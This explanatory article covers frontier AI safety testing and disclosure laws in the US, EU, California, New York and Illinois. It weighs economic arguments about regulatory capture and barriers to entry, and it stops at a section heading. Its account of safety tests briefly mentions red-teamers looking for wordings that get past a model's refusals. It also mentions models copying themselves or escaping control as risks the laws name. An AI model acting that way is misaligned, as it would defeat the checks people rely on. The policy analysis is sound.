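# Safety testing and disclosure rules for frontier AI training runs: regulatory capture, barriers to entry and the cost of compliance

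## What the rules require, and what "capture" and "barrier to entry" mean

Frontier AI safety rules are laws and government programmes aimed at the developers of the largest artificial intelligence models. Most require a developer to check a model for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or designing biological weapons, and to tell the public or a government how it manages the danger. The United States issued its first such rule by executive order in October 2023. The European Union passed a law in 2024 and California passed one in 2025. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

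Critics of the rules argue that a rich company can comply more easily than a newcomer can, and that the largest developers support the rules, or helped to shape them, for that reason. Defenders answer that testing costs very little compared with training. A third view is that the results of the tests matter far more than their cost, because a developer that finds its model dangerous may be unable to release it. Judging between these views requires knowing what the rules oblige a developer to do and what "regulatory capture" and "barrier to entry" mean. Political scientists and economists use both terms more strictly than most people who argue about AI.

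### Training runs, safety tests and open weights

A large AI model consists of many numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. Developers set these numbers by training the model. A cluster of specialised chips processes a very large amount of text and other data in batches, and after each batch a program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. In later stages, developers tune the model on examples of good answers or reward it for completing tasks. The whole process is called a training run, and a frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale of its time.

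Lawmakers needed a measure of scale and mostly chose the total amount of arithmetic. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. For the usual design of language model, engineers estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of data would thus need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or roughly 10^26 FLOP, which is the figure in the American laws. A cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second would need a million seconds for that at full theoretical speed, a little under twelve days. At a third of full speed, which is nearer to practice, it would need about five weeks.

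A FLOP count measures the size of a training run, but finding out how dangerous the resulting model is requires testing. Most safety tests fall into a few kinds, and the simplest is the automated benchmark. This is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a known scoring method, such as laboratory troubleshooting questions or practice computer systems with a planted security flaw. The developer runs the model through the set, often many times and with different tools, and counts the successes. Once the set is built, repeating it on the next model takes mostly computer time. However, a high score on written questions may not mean the model can do harm, and a low score may only mean that the testers did not draw out its full ability.

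In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. A biologist may spend days trying to get usable help with a pathogen from the model, while a security researcher looks for wordings that get past its refusals. This can find failures that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but the results depend on who the experts are and how long they have.

A human uplift trial comes closest to measuring what regulators care about, which is whether people can do more harm with the model than without it. The organisers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. One group may use the model, and the other may use only ordinary resources such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference in success rates. Suppose that 20 of 50 people succeed with the model and 12 of 50 without it. The estimated uplift is 16 percentage points, but with groups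 that small the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 18 points either way, so the result is compatible with no uplift. A convincing trial therefore needs many participants, and it takes weeks whatever the developer's size.

Testers also have to decide whether to measure the model alone or the model with its safeguards (the filters and trained refusals that stop users from reaching a dangerous ability). The 2023 US executive order settled this in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which included any model with the listed dangerous abilities, even if its developer supplied it with safeguards against using them (Federal Register, 2023).

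The distinction matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can later add a filter or cut off an abusive customer. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so testing the bare model is close to testing the product.

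### The rules, from 2023 to December 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It required companies developing the most capable models, or showing an intent to do so, to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests. According to the Federal Register text, until federal guidance on testing existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

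The order did not make any release depend on the results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have turned the duty into quarterly notifications. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025).

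The EU AI Act (2024) went further and made testing itself a legal duty. The duty applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and a model is presumed to be one when its training passes a compute threshold. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which in practice means red-teaming. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the European Commission's supervisory body for these models), and protect the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Act lets the Commission fine providers from August 2026, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. Developers who sign it must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time of release,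 but they don't need permission to release the model.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, became the template for other states. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold as a "frontier developer". Those with high enough revenue are also "large frontier developers". Developers below the revenue threshold must publish a basic report when they release a model, covering, for example, its intended uses and supported languages. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model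 will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident involving weapons assistance, certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control.

Only the large developers have the heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, respond to them, use outside testers and secure their model weights. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models inside the company.

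The statute leaves much to the developer. It lists no required tests and sets no level of danger at which a release must stop. A company could comply with a framework that provided for only thin testing, so long as it followed the framework, described its approach honestly and covered the required topics. The penalty clause gives the framework some force. Each failure by a developer to follow its own framework is a violation that carries a penalty of up to $1 million, though only the state's Attorney General can sue. Staff who assess or manage safety risks have legal protection if they report a breach, which helps because outsiders would struggle to discover one.

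Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment of 27 March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law by adopting its compute and revenue thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The two laws impose largely the same duties, but New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

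New York also differs in having set up an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. Mondaq notes that this office can write further rules, so this less visible difference may matter more over time. The Act applies from 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by that date. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is already open and that the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

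*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the third state law on the same template and names mandatory independent audits as its most notable addition. Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from 1 January 2028 a large developer must have a framework like California's and must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, under security conditions that the developer sets. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

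This audit checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework required. It does not test the model, and the auditor need not repeat any experiments. A developer could therefore pass even if its model is dangerous, as long as it assessed and disclosed the model as promised. It could also fail because of missing paperwork when the model is harmless.

From 1 January 2027, the engrossed text of the Illinois bill would also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the clause does not mention test results.

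The most recent federal measure is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to build a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then offer the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before the public release. The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

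In early December 2026, no federal statute overrode the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement among the attempts to override them, while the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, awaited the next Congress. A few days later, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

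| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Disclosure | Outside audit | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Revoked January 2025 | To the federal government | No | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | In force | To the AI Office; testing is mandatory | No yearly audit | No |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | To the public and the state | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Applies from 1 January 2027 | To the public and the state, with registration | No | No |
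| SB 315 (Illinois) | Applies from 1 January 2027 | To the public and the state, with filing and fee | Yearly, from 2028 | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | In force, voluntary | Early model access for the government | No | No |

The last column is surprising because people often discuss these rules as a form of licensing. Under an approval rule, such as the one for new medicines, a product can't be sold until an official approves it. The applicant has to pay for tests, wait for a decision and risk refusal, and the official has discretion that somebody might try to influence. A disclosure rule imposes at most the cost of the tests, since the developer can publish its report and release the model on the same day. The rule still creates indirect pressure, because a company that publishes an alarming result has to face its customers, insurers and possibly a court. An argument that licensing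 shuts out competitors therefore needs further support before it applies to SB 53, although some critics fear that a disclosure law will be the first stage of an approval law, as it can be.

### Regulatory capture

The idea that industries bend regulation to their own ends is old, but its modern form comes mostly from the economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. A few large firms each have much to gain from a favourable rule and can organise to get it, while millions of consumers each lose a little and usually don't notice. Stigler thought industries also sought control over the entry of rivals, which is why capture and barriers to entry are so often discussed together.

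Taken loosely, capture theory is too easy to confirm, because most rules benefit some company and most large companies lobby. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss tried to set a standard of proof. They define regulation as captured when it is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture must therefore explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and give evidence that the industry intended the shift and did something that could have caused it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new system, from weak capture, where special interests have spoiled part of a rule that still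 does more good than harm.

SB 53 shows how hard this standard is to meet. The California Legislature found in the statute that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, as "an industry best practice", and the law made such frameworks compulsory. A critic can fairly say that the incumbents' own practice became an obligation for everyone. But lawmakers concerned only with the public interest might have done the same, because the practice already existed and people knew it was workable. To decide between these explanations, one would need to know what the companies asked for and why, and whether a law that served the public better was feasible.

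Firms seldom write down a wish to harm competitors, so the standard's demand for proof of intent will miss some real cases. People also disagree about what the public interest in AI is. Someone who expects catastrophe from the next generation of models will judge the same rule against different ideals than someone who expects cures for disease. Influence can also be unintentional. In the same volume, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they respect its people, identify with them or move in the same circles. This is plausible in AI, where many of the experts work at a few companies, and a search for written evidence of intent would not detect it.

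Capture can also weaken regulation. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry gets regulation loosened or left unenforced against the public interest. Looking for capture only in the rules that were passed assumes which direction the companies were pushing. The revocation of a reporting duty, or a clause that rules out licensing, can therefore be examined for capture just as a new duty can, and showing capture requires the same proof.

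### Barriers to entry

Economists have never agreed on a definition of a barrier to entry, and the disagreement bears directly on safety tests. Joe Bain's *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), which founded the subject, counts as a barrier anything that lets established firms keep prices above the competitive level in the long run without attracting new firms, including the scale at which a firm has to operate. Stigler's *The Organization of Industry* (1968) defines a barrier more narrowly, as a cost that a firm seeking to enter must bear but firms already in the industry do not.

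An invented case shows the difference. Suppose that training a competitive model costs anyone $1 billion, and that one firm already sells such a model. If a second firm entered, prices would fall and each firm would take in $1.05 billion over the life of its model, after running costs. The newcomer would make a $50 million profit, so it enters. Now suppose the government charges every developer $100 million to test each model. The newcomer would then lose $50 million, so it stays out. The established firm pays the same fee, keeps the market to itself and goes on charging a high price.

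Bain would call the fee a barrier because it lets the incumbent keep its price high without attracting a rival, while Stigler would not, because the incumbent pays it too. The newcomer enters if its expected revenue R exceeds its training cost T plus the fee F. Both economists would accept that a higher F makes this condition harder to meet, but they disagree about which obstacles count as barriers. Whether the fee is a barrier on Bain's view also depends on its size. At $10 million, the newcomer in the example would still clear $40 million and enter.

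Much of the disagreement over fixed compliance costs, which do not shrink with the size of the firm, is about which definition of a barrier to entry to use. A $10 million compliance cost is ten cents per customer for a firm with 100 million customers and ten dollars per customer for a firm with one million. Bain's approach takes the smaller firm's disadvantage into account, while Stigler's compares the two firms at the same output, where the cost is equal. Bain's definition suits someone concerned with how many developers there will be and what they will charge, but it covers nearly every large expense. Under it, the $1 billion for training is also a barrier, and a far bigger one than the compliance cost. Stigler's definition is better for identifying unequal treatment but can miss a market that has only one seller.

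Unlike the fee in the example, real rules seldom affect all firms equally, and they can put either newcomers or incumbents at a disadvantage. Incumbents built their businesses on models they released before any of these laws applied, whereas a newcomer must comply from its first frontier model. That is a barrier even by Stigler's test if we compare costs over each firm's whole life, but not if we compare what each must spend on its next model. The state laws give independent start-ups an advantage, because they require the framework, the risk summaries and, in Illinois, the audit only from developers with large revenues. An independent start-up therefore avoids most of the cost that its established rivals bear, but one owned by a large group does not, because its affiliates' revenue counts.

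Regulatory capture and barriers to entry can occur together or separately. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, admitted no new major carrier between 1938 and 1978, and many economists regard it as a case of both. Drug approval keeps out small firms that cannot pay for large clinical trials, but legislators did not require trials as a favour to the big drug companies. An industry might also win a safety law so weak that any firm can comply, which would be capture without a barrier to entry.

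The two questions also need different evidence. The evidence for capture comes from drafts, lobbying records and one's account of the public interest. Assessing exclusion requires comparing the cost of compliance with the total cost of entering the market, and finding out whether any firm was close enough to the margin for the added cost to matter. A letter in which a company asked for an expensive test in order to hurt a rival would be strong evidence of attempted capture, but it would not show whether the rival could afford the test.

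## The case that the rules protect the largest developers

Several of the companies that frontier AI rules would bind have asked for such rules, and critics see self-interest in the request. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (2026) recounts. That autumn, two weeks after California's SB 53 became law, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was chiefly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups. Pietsch (2025) quotes the post in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack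 "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Sacks made a fuller argument on 13 September 2026, just after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies and the government to slow development. Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed with Amodei. In a reply that Townhall (2026) quotes at length, Sacks told them to go ahead. He argued that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down whenever they like without a suspension of antitrust law, an approval process that overrides product liability, or evaluators to police competitors who are further behind. If they make such a framework a condition of slowing down, he wrote, the public will know that this was "just another bid for regulatory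 capture".

This challenge works as a test of motive because a company that only wants safety can act today, without the rules for others that a company seeking protection would need. But a sincere company could also fail the test, because if it slows down alone, a rival may release an equally dangerous model a few months later. Sacks thinks no rival is close enough for that to matter. Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator who is also critical of the companies, disagrees. In a column that Townhall published the same month, he puts the best open models only about four months behind the best closed ones. If he is right, the two leaders could not hold back the frontier for long alone.

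Erickson also argues that audits are fixed costs, which a large company can absorb easily and a start-up cannot, whereas liability grows with what a product does. (He discloses that Claude wrote nearly all of the column at his request, so its factual claims need support from elsewhere.) He adds that Anthropic would clear the threshold of an approval process based on model size and start-ups would not. This is less convincing, because a size threshold determines which developers have to apply. The process could hurt a start-up only once it trained a model large enough to be covered.

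The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (2026) makes a similar point about "deep-pocketed" firms but adds a way for incumbents to gain even if compliance costs nothing. The leading developers lose money because each has to keep up with the others. If they all slow down together, each can spend less without fear of being overtaken. Such a deal fails if members can cheat in secret, so they want to see inside one another's businesses. The article compares this with the American railways, which wanted freight rates published because secret discounts were undermining their agreed prices. By this argument, a disclosure rule could help a cartel by making cheating visible.

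The same article describes how Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, proposed trade associations during the Depression to keep prices high, and tried to limit the plan to firms with at least 50 employees. It compares that limit to today's frontier thresholds. But the comparison fits poorly with the article's other prediction, that regulation will kill off new companies, because a cartel that binds only large firms leaves small ones free to undercut it.

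Some people who worry about capture still want rules. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2026), in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, describes years of intense lobbying for laws that would produce capture or suppress open source. As an example of excessive regulation, he notes that many American states require hundreds of hours of training for a licence to braid hair, although the worst likely outcome is lice or an infection. Yet Ng calls the voluntary federal order of June 2026 a reasonable compromise, because he thinks AI's new ability to find software flaws is a legitimate risk. He worries, however, that a real danger gives lobbyists a better argument for excessive rules.

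Max von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he accepts that many people in the companies are sincerely concerned about safety, but he warns against letting them "basically form a safety cartel". He wants public bodies to set the obligations and cites the EU AI Act as an example. Sacks and von Thun both fear that the leading companies will write the rules, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions about regulation.

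### Why an industry would want to be regulated

All these critics rely on an idea that Stigler worked out in detail in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry can profit from the state's power to coerce people, which no company has, in four main ways: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Subsidies attract new firms, which then take a share of the money. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He reasoned that refiners chose the quota because they would have had to share the cash with every newcomer. He hypothesized more generally that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

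He also tested whether business interests could explain the details of a safety rule. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across 48 states, Stigler found higher limits for four-wheeled trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances (so trucks threatened them less), and where more roads had good surfaces. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. The result supports the view that railways and farmers influenced the rules, but the link with road surfaces could also reflect officials' efforts to protect the roads.

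In AI, the obvious substitute is the open-weight model, which a customer can run without paying the developer for each use. Erickson and The American Conservative both suspect that these models are the real target of the proposed rules. A law could burden open-weight models more than closed ones without mentioning them, for instance by requiring controls that a developer cannot apply after users have downloaded the weights.

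Stigler's theory allows for regulation that favours smaller firms. He noted that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and that they tend to receive larger favours relative to their size. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent. State AI laws that place most duties on developers with large revenues are closer to this pattern than to protection for incumbents.

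Later scholars have been cautious in their claims for Stigler's article. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", and an essay in ProMarket calls its most famous line, that industries generally acquire their regulation, an overclaim. The economist Sam Peltzman makes a milder argument, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that a rule can do good on balance and still reduce competition. His examples include drug approval and the bank rules of 2010, which drove many smaller banks out of business. Peltzman's version suits critics of AI rules best, because they can accept that the dangers are real and the tests useful while still counting lost competition as a drawback.

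### How a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs

Stigler explained why a whole industry might want protection from outsiders. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why one company might want a burden that falls on its rivals as well as itself. They modelled a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. The small firms sell whatever is profitable at the going price, and the dominant firm serves the remaining customers. If a new rule makes each unit more expensive for the small firms to produce, they produce less. The dominant firm can then charge more for the same output. It is sure to gain if

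Δp > ΔAC,

where Δp is the price increase it can now obtain without selling less, and ΔAC is the increase in its own average cost. If the rule lets it charge $3 more per unit and costs it $1 per unit, it makes an extra $2 on each. The authors thought this a more believable strategy than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss in the hope of recovering the money after its rivals have gone. Raising rivals' costs can pay immediately, even if nobody leaves the market, and can be hard to reverse. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

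Safety testing doesn't quite fit this model, because its cost is fixed and doesn't make one more user any more expensive to serve. A rival that pays for the test and stays in the market has no reason to charge more. The gain has to come from keeping the rival out altogether, which is the case that Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, analysed. Let π(n) be the profit of each of n competing firms before fixed costs, and suppose that a rule raises every firm's fixed costs from F to F′. With two firms, the second has no reason to operate if

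F′ ≥ π(2),

and the first comes out ahead if

π(1) − F′ > π(2) − F.

Both conditions can hold when the firms pay exactly the same amount.

The earlier hypothetical example, with a $1 billion training run and a $100 million testing fee, shows how the rules could protect an incumbent, if we suppose it would take in $2.2 billion with the market to itself.

| Testing fee for each developer | Newcomer's decision | Incumbent's profit |
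|---|---|---|
| None | Enters and makes $50 million | $50 million |
| $10 million | Enters and makes $40 million | $40 million |
| $100 million | Stays out | $1.1 billion |

The incumbent pays the $100 million and is still more than a billion dollars better off. On these figures, it would gain from any fee between $50 million and $1.15 billion. Below $50 million, the newcomer enters anyway and the fee is a pure loss to the incumbent. An incumbent that supports a rule this cheap is therefore not protecting itself by keeping newcomers out, though it may have other aims. The cost of real testing relative to a training run helps show both whether the rules exclude newcomers and why incumbents might support them.

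The example also makes the strategy look more profitable by having only one incumbent. Hviid and Olczak show that exclusion can still be profitable with more firms in the market, as long as each additional competitor reduces profits by less than the one before, which is true of most standard models. But the same condition means that the gain from exclusion shrinks as the number of competitors grows. A developer that already faces four strong rivals gains much less from keeping out a fifth than a monopolist gains from keeping out its first. The four existing rivals also benefit from the exclusion, which makes the developer less willing to pay for the lobbying.

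### Bootleggers and Baptists

The theory so far treats companies as calculating and leaves out people who support the rules because they fear a catastrophe. The economist Bruce Yandle included such people. He went to work in Washington in 1976 expecting to teach regulators about costs, and was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing expensive rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this with the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such a law on moral grounds, and bootleggers support it because they sell more illegal alcohol when the legal sellers are shut. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state publicly, and both groups get the law they want without having to agree on why.

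The American Conservative applies Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI, with the leading developers as the bootleggers. The comparison lets critics make their case without calling every safety advocate a fraud. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher whom Tom's Hardware also interviewed, thinks the companies are worried about both safety and their business. She finds it suspicious that they called for a slowdown just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them on price. In Yandle's story the two motives belonged to different people, but an AI company, or even a single executive, can have both, which makes intent even harder to establish.

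But a bootlegger's support for a law is weak evidence of whether the law is good. A Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness even though it enriches bootleggers, and a testing law might prevent a disaster even though it suits Anthropic. Yandle's theory is a reason to look closely at a rule's details, such as who has to comply and whether a cheaper rule would work as well.

### From cheap reports to costly approvals

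Much of this theory concerns rules that are expensive or that block entry outright, while the frontier AI laws mostly require documents. A ratchet argument can connect the two. It holds that a disclosure law makes a later approval law easier to pass. Legislators first define which models count, choose an agency, and give it staff. Developers then file reports, and alarming results in some of them strengthen the case for stricter control. Legislators who want approvals can now amend the existing law instead of designing a new one. By then the incumbents have compliance departments and good relations with the agency, so a stricter rule costs them less than it costs a newcomer.

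Yandle suggested that such a process might not reverse because a regulation is the product of an expensive political struggle, and the winners will defend it. The state laws also provide some evidence that the rules are growing, since Illinois and New York both started from California's template and went further.

At the federal level, alarm over a new model moved policy towards approvals more than an earlier disclosure rule had. President Biden's reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it, so the Trump administration had no reporting rule to build on when, according to Platformer, it began to discuss government review of models before release in spring 2026. Its own officials had mocked that kind of measure. They were now reacting to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. The order that followed was voluntary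 and disclaimed any licensing power.

Yandle's own article also complicates the ratchet argument, which assumes that the first rules stay in place. He thought paperwork was the easiest kind of regulation to cut back, because reducing it can save money for both companies and officials. A duty to file reports may therefore be easier to repeal than an approval system.

### Seventy-nine applications and no new airline

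An approval system can end up keeping new companies out of a market, as it did under the Civil Aeronautics Board. An airline needed the Board's certificate to fly the major routes between American states. Sixteen of these "trunk" airlines existed when Congress passed the Civil Aeronautics Act in 1938, according to FindLaw (1998). Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, which dates from the last years of the system, counts 79 applications for trunk certificates after 1950, many from companies that wanted to offer lower fares, and the Board granted none of them. In the four decades after 1938, the air travel market grew to more than 240 times its original size.

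This is unusually direct evidence of exclusion. In most industries nobody can count the companies that never started, but here they filed applications. The market also grew too fast for slow demand to explain the refusals. It is weaker evidence of intent, because a board that sincerely wanted to protect a young industry from ruinous competition might also have refused many applicants. However, 79 refusals over decades of rapid growth are hard to defend on that ground.

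Entry did not stop completely. The Heritage Foundation counts 86 other airlines that joined the market after 1938, but without trunk certificates. An AI approval system could have a similar result, leaving many companies free to build small models but hardly any able to join the leaders. That would require officials to have the power to refuse approval. The Board's task included deciding whether the public needed another airline, while an AI safety regulator would judge whether a model was dangerous.

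### What happened to small suppliers under European privacy law

A rule can also hurt small companies without anyone refusing them permission. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is often used as an example because it limited how companies could use personal data and took effect on a known date, 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers' servers each site contacted.

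One week after the law took effect, websites' use of such suppliers had fallen by 15 per cent. Three quarters of the drop came within a two-day window around the deadline, which makes another cause unlikely. Websites were more likely to keep their largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. In advertising, use of suppliers fell by 24 per cent and concentration rose by about 25 per cent.

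Most of this had reversed by the end of 2018, when overall use and concentration were back at their earlier levels, though advertising was still about 6 per cent more concentrated. The later journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports the same pattern. The recovery is hard to interpret because the use of these services had been growing for years and the researchers had no clean comparison group. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have relaxed once they saw no enforcement. The study measured market shares, not prices, so it does not show whether websites paid more.

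Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, attributed larger and longer-lasting damage to the GDPR. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps left when the law took effect, and the rate of new apps then fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that quickly reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much, which suggests that the missing apps weren't all bad products. Using a statistical model of the market, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32 per cent of the benefit they got from apps.

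Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, replied within days that Google itself had begun removing outdated apps from its Play Store and had tightened its review of new ones. The number of apps fell by more than 116,000 in one day, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which served customers under the same law, showed no comparable drop. Europe also provided less than 18 per cent of the Play Store's revenue. This reply seriously weakens the figure for departures. Stricter reviews could also explain part of the fall in new apps, which casts doubt on the estimated loss to consumers because that estimate rests on the fall.

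The best evidence in the study may be a survey of 650 German app developers that Janßen and colleagues ran in October 2019. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Google's clean-up can't explain those answers. The respondents were all still in business, so the survey could understate the harm. But they may also have blamed an unpopular law for apps that were failing anyway.

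### What small-developer exemptions change

The GDPR applied to any company that handled the personal data of people in the EU, including the smallest app developers. But the state AI laws place no duties on a small software company that uses someone else's model, and only the basic duties on an independent start-up that trains its own frontier model. We therefore can't use the app study to estimate how many AI start-ups such laws will deter.

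In the two-firm example, exempting the newcomer from the fee reverses the result. The newcomer keeps its expected profit of $50 million and enters, while the incumbent pays $100 million and loses money. An incumbent that wanted to exclude rivals would have no reason to ask for such a law unless it expected legislators to remove the exemption later. The EU AI Act protects small developers less, because its duties depend on the model, not the company's revenue.

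The web study is still relevant to exempt companies because the small suppliers in it lost business through their customers' choices. A website that feared legal trouble could reduce its risk by keeping only well-known suppliers. A hospital or bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a large developer with a published safety framework and an outside audit to a start-up that the law exempted from both. The start-up might then have to buy an audit anyway to win customers. An exemption from the legal duty would not prevent customers from choosing this way. That they would do so in AI is conjecture, however, and in the web market most of the shift away from small suppliers disappeared within about seven months.

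Exemptions would also be hard to keep under an approval rule. Lawmakers can reasonably excuse a small company from writing reports it can barely afford, but they would have much less reason to let it release a model that officials would have stopped a large company from releasing, since the model is equally dangerous in either case. If disclosure laws became approval laws, the safety argument for the change would also support covering small developers.

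## The case that testing is too cheap to keep competitors out

Defenders of mandatory testing reply to critics that the cost of developing a frontier model keeps newcomers out, rather than the cost of testing it. A company needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, the electricity to run them and highly paid researchers. They argue that anyone who can pay for all that can also pay for testing, so the price of testing won't change anyone's decision to enter.

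Claudia Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, accepted that the market was too concentrated but blamed the cost of training. She pointed to the "quasi-acquisitions" of three start-ups, Inflection AI, Adept and Character AI. All three happened before any law required developers to test for dangerous capabilities, so testing laws can't have caused them. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US China Arms Race* adds that small companies could not afford to operate in this market with or without regulation. (Wilson was an analyst at the Center, an advocacy group.)

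*SB 1047 Is Weakened* dismisses as "Obvious Nonsense" the idea that a firm spending over $100 million on compute is a "little guy" who can't cope with ordinary regulation. The commentary is about a Californian safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### Compute as the real barrier

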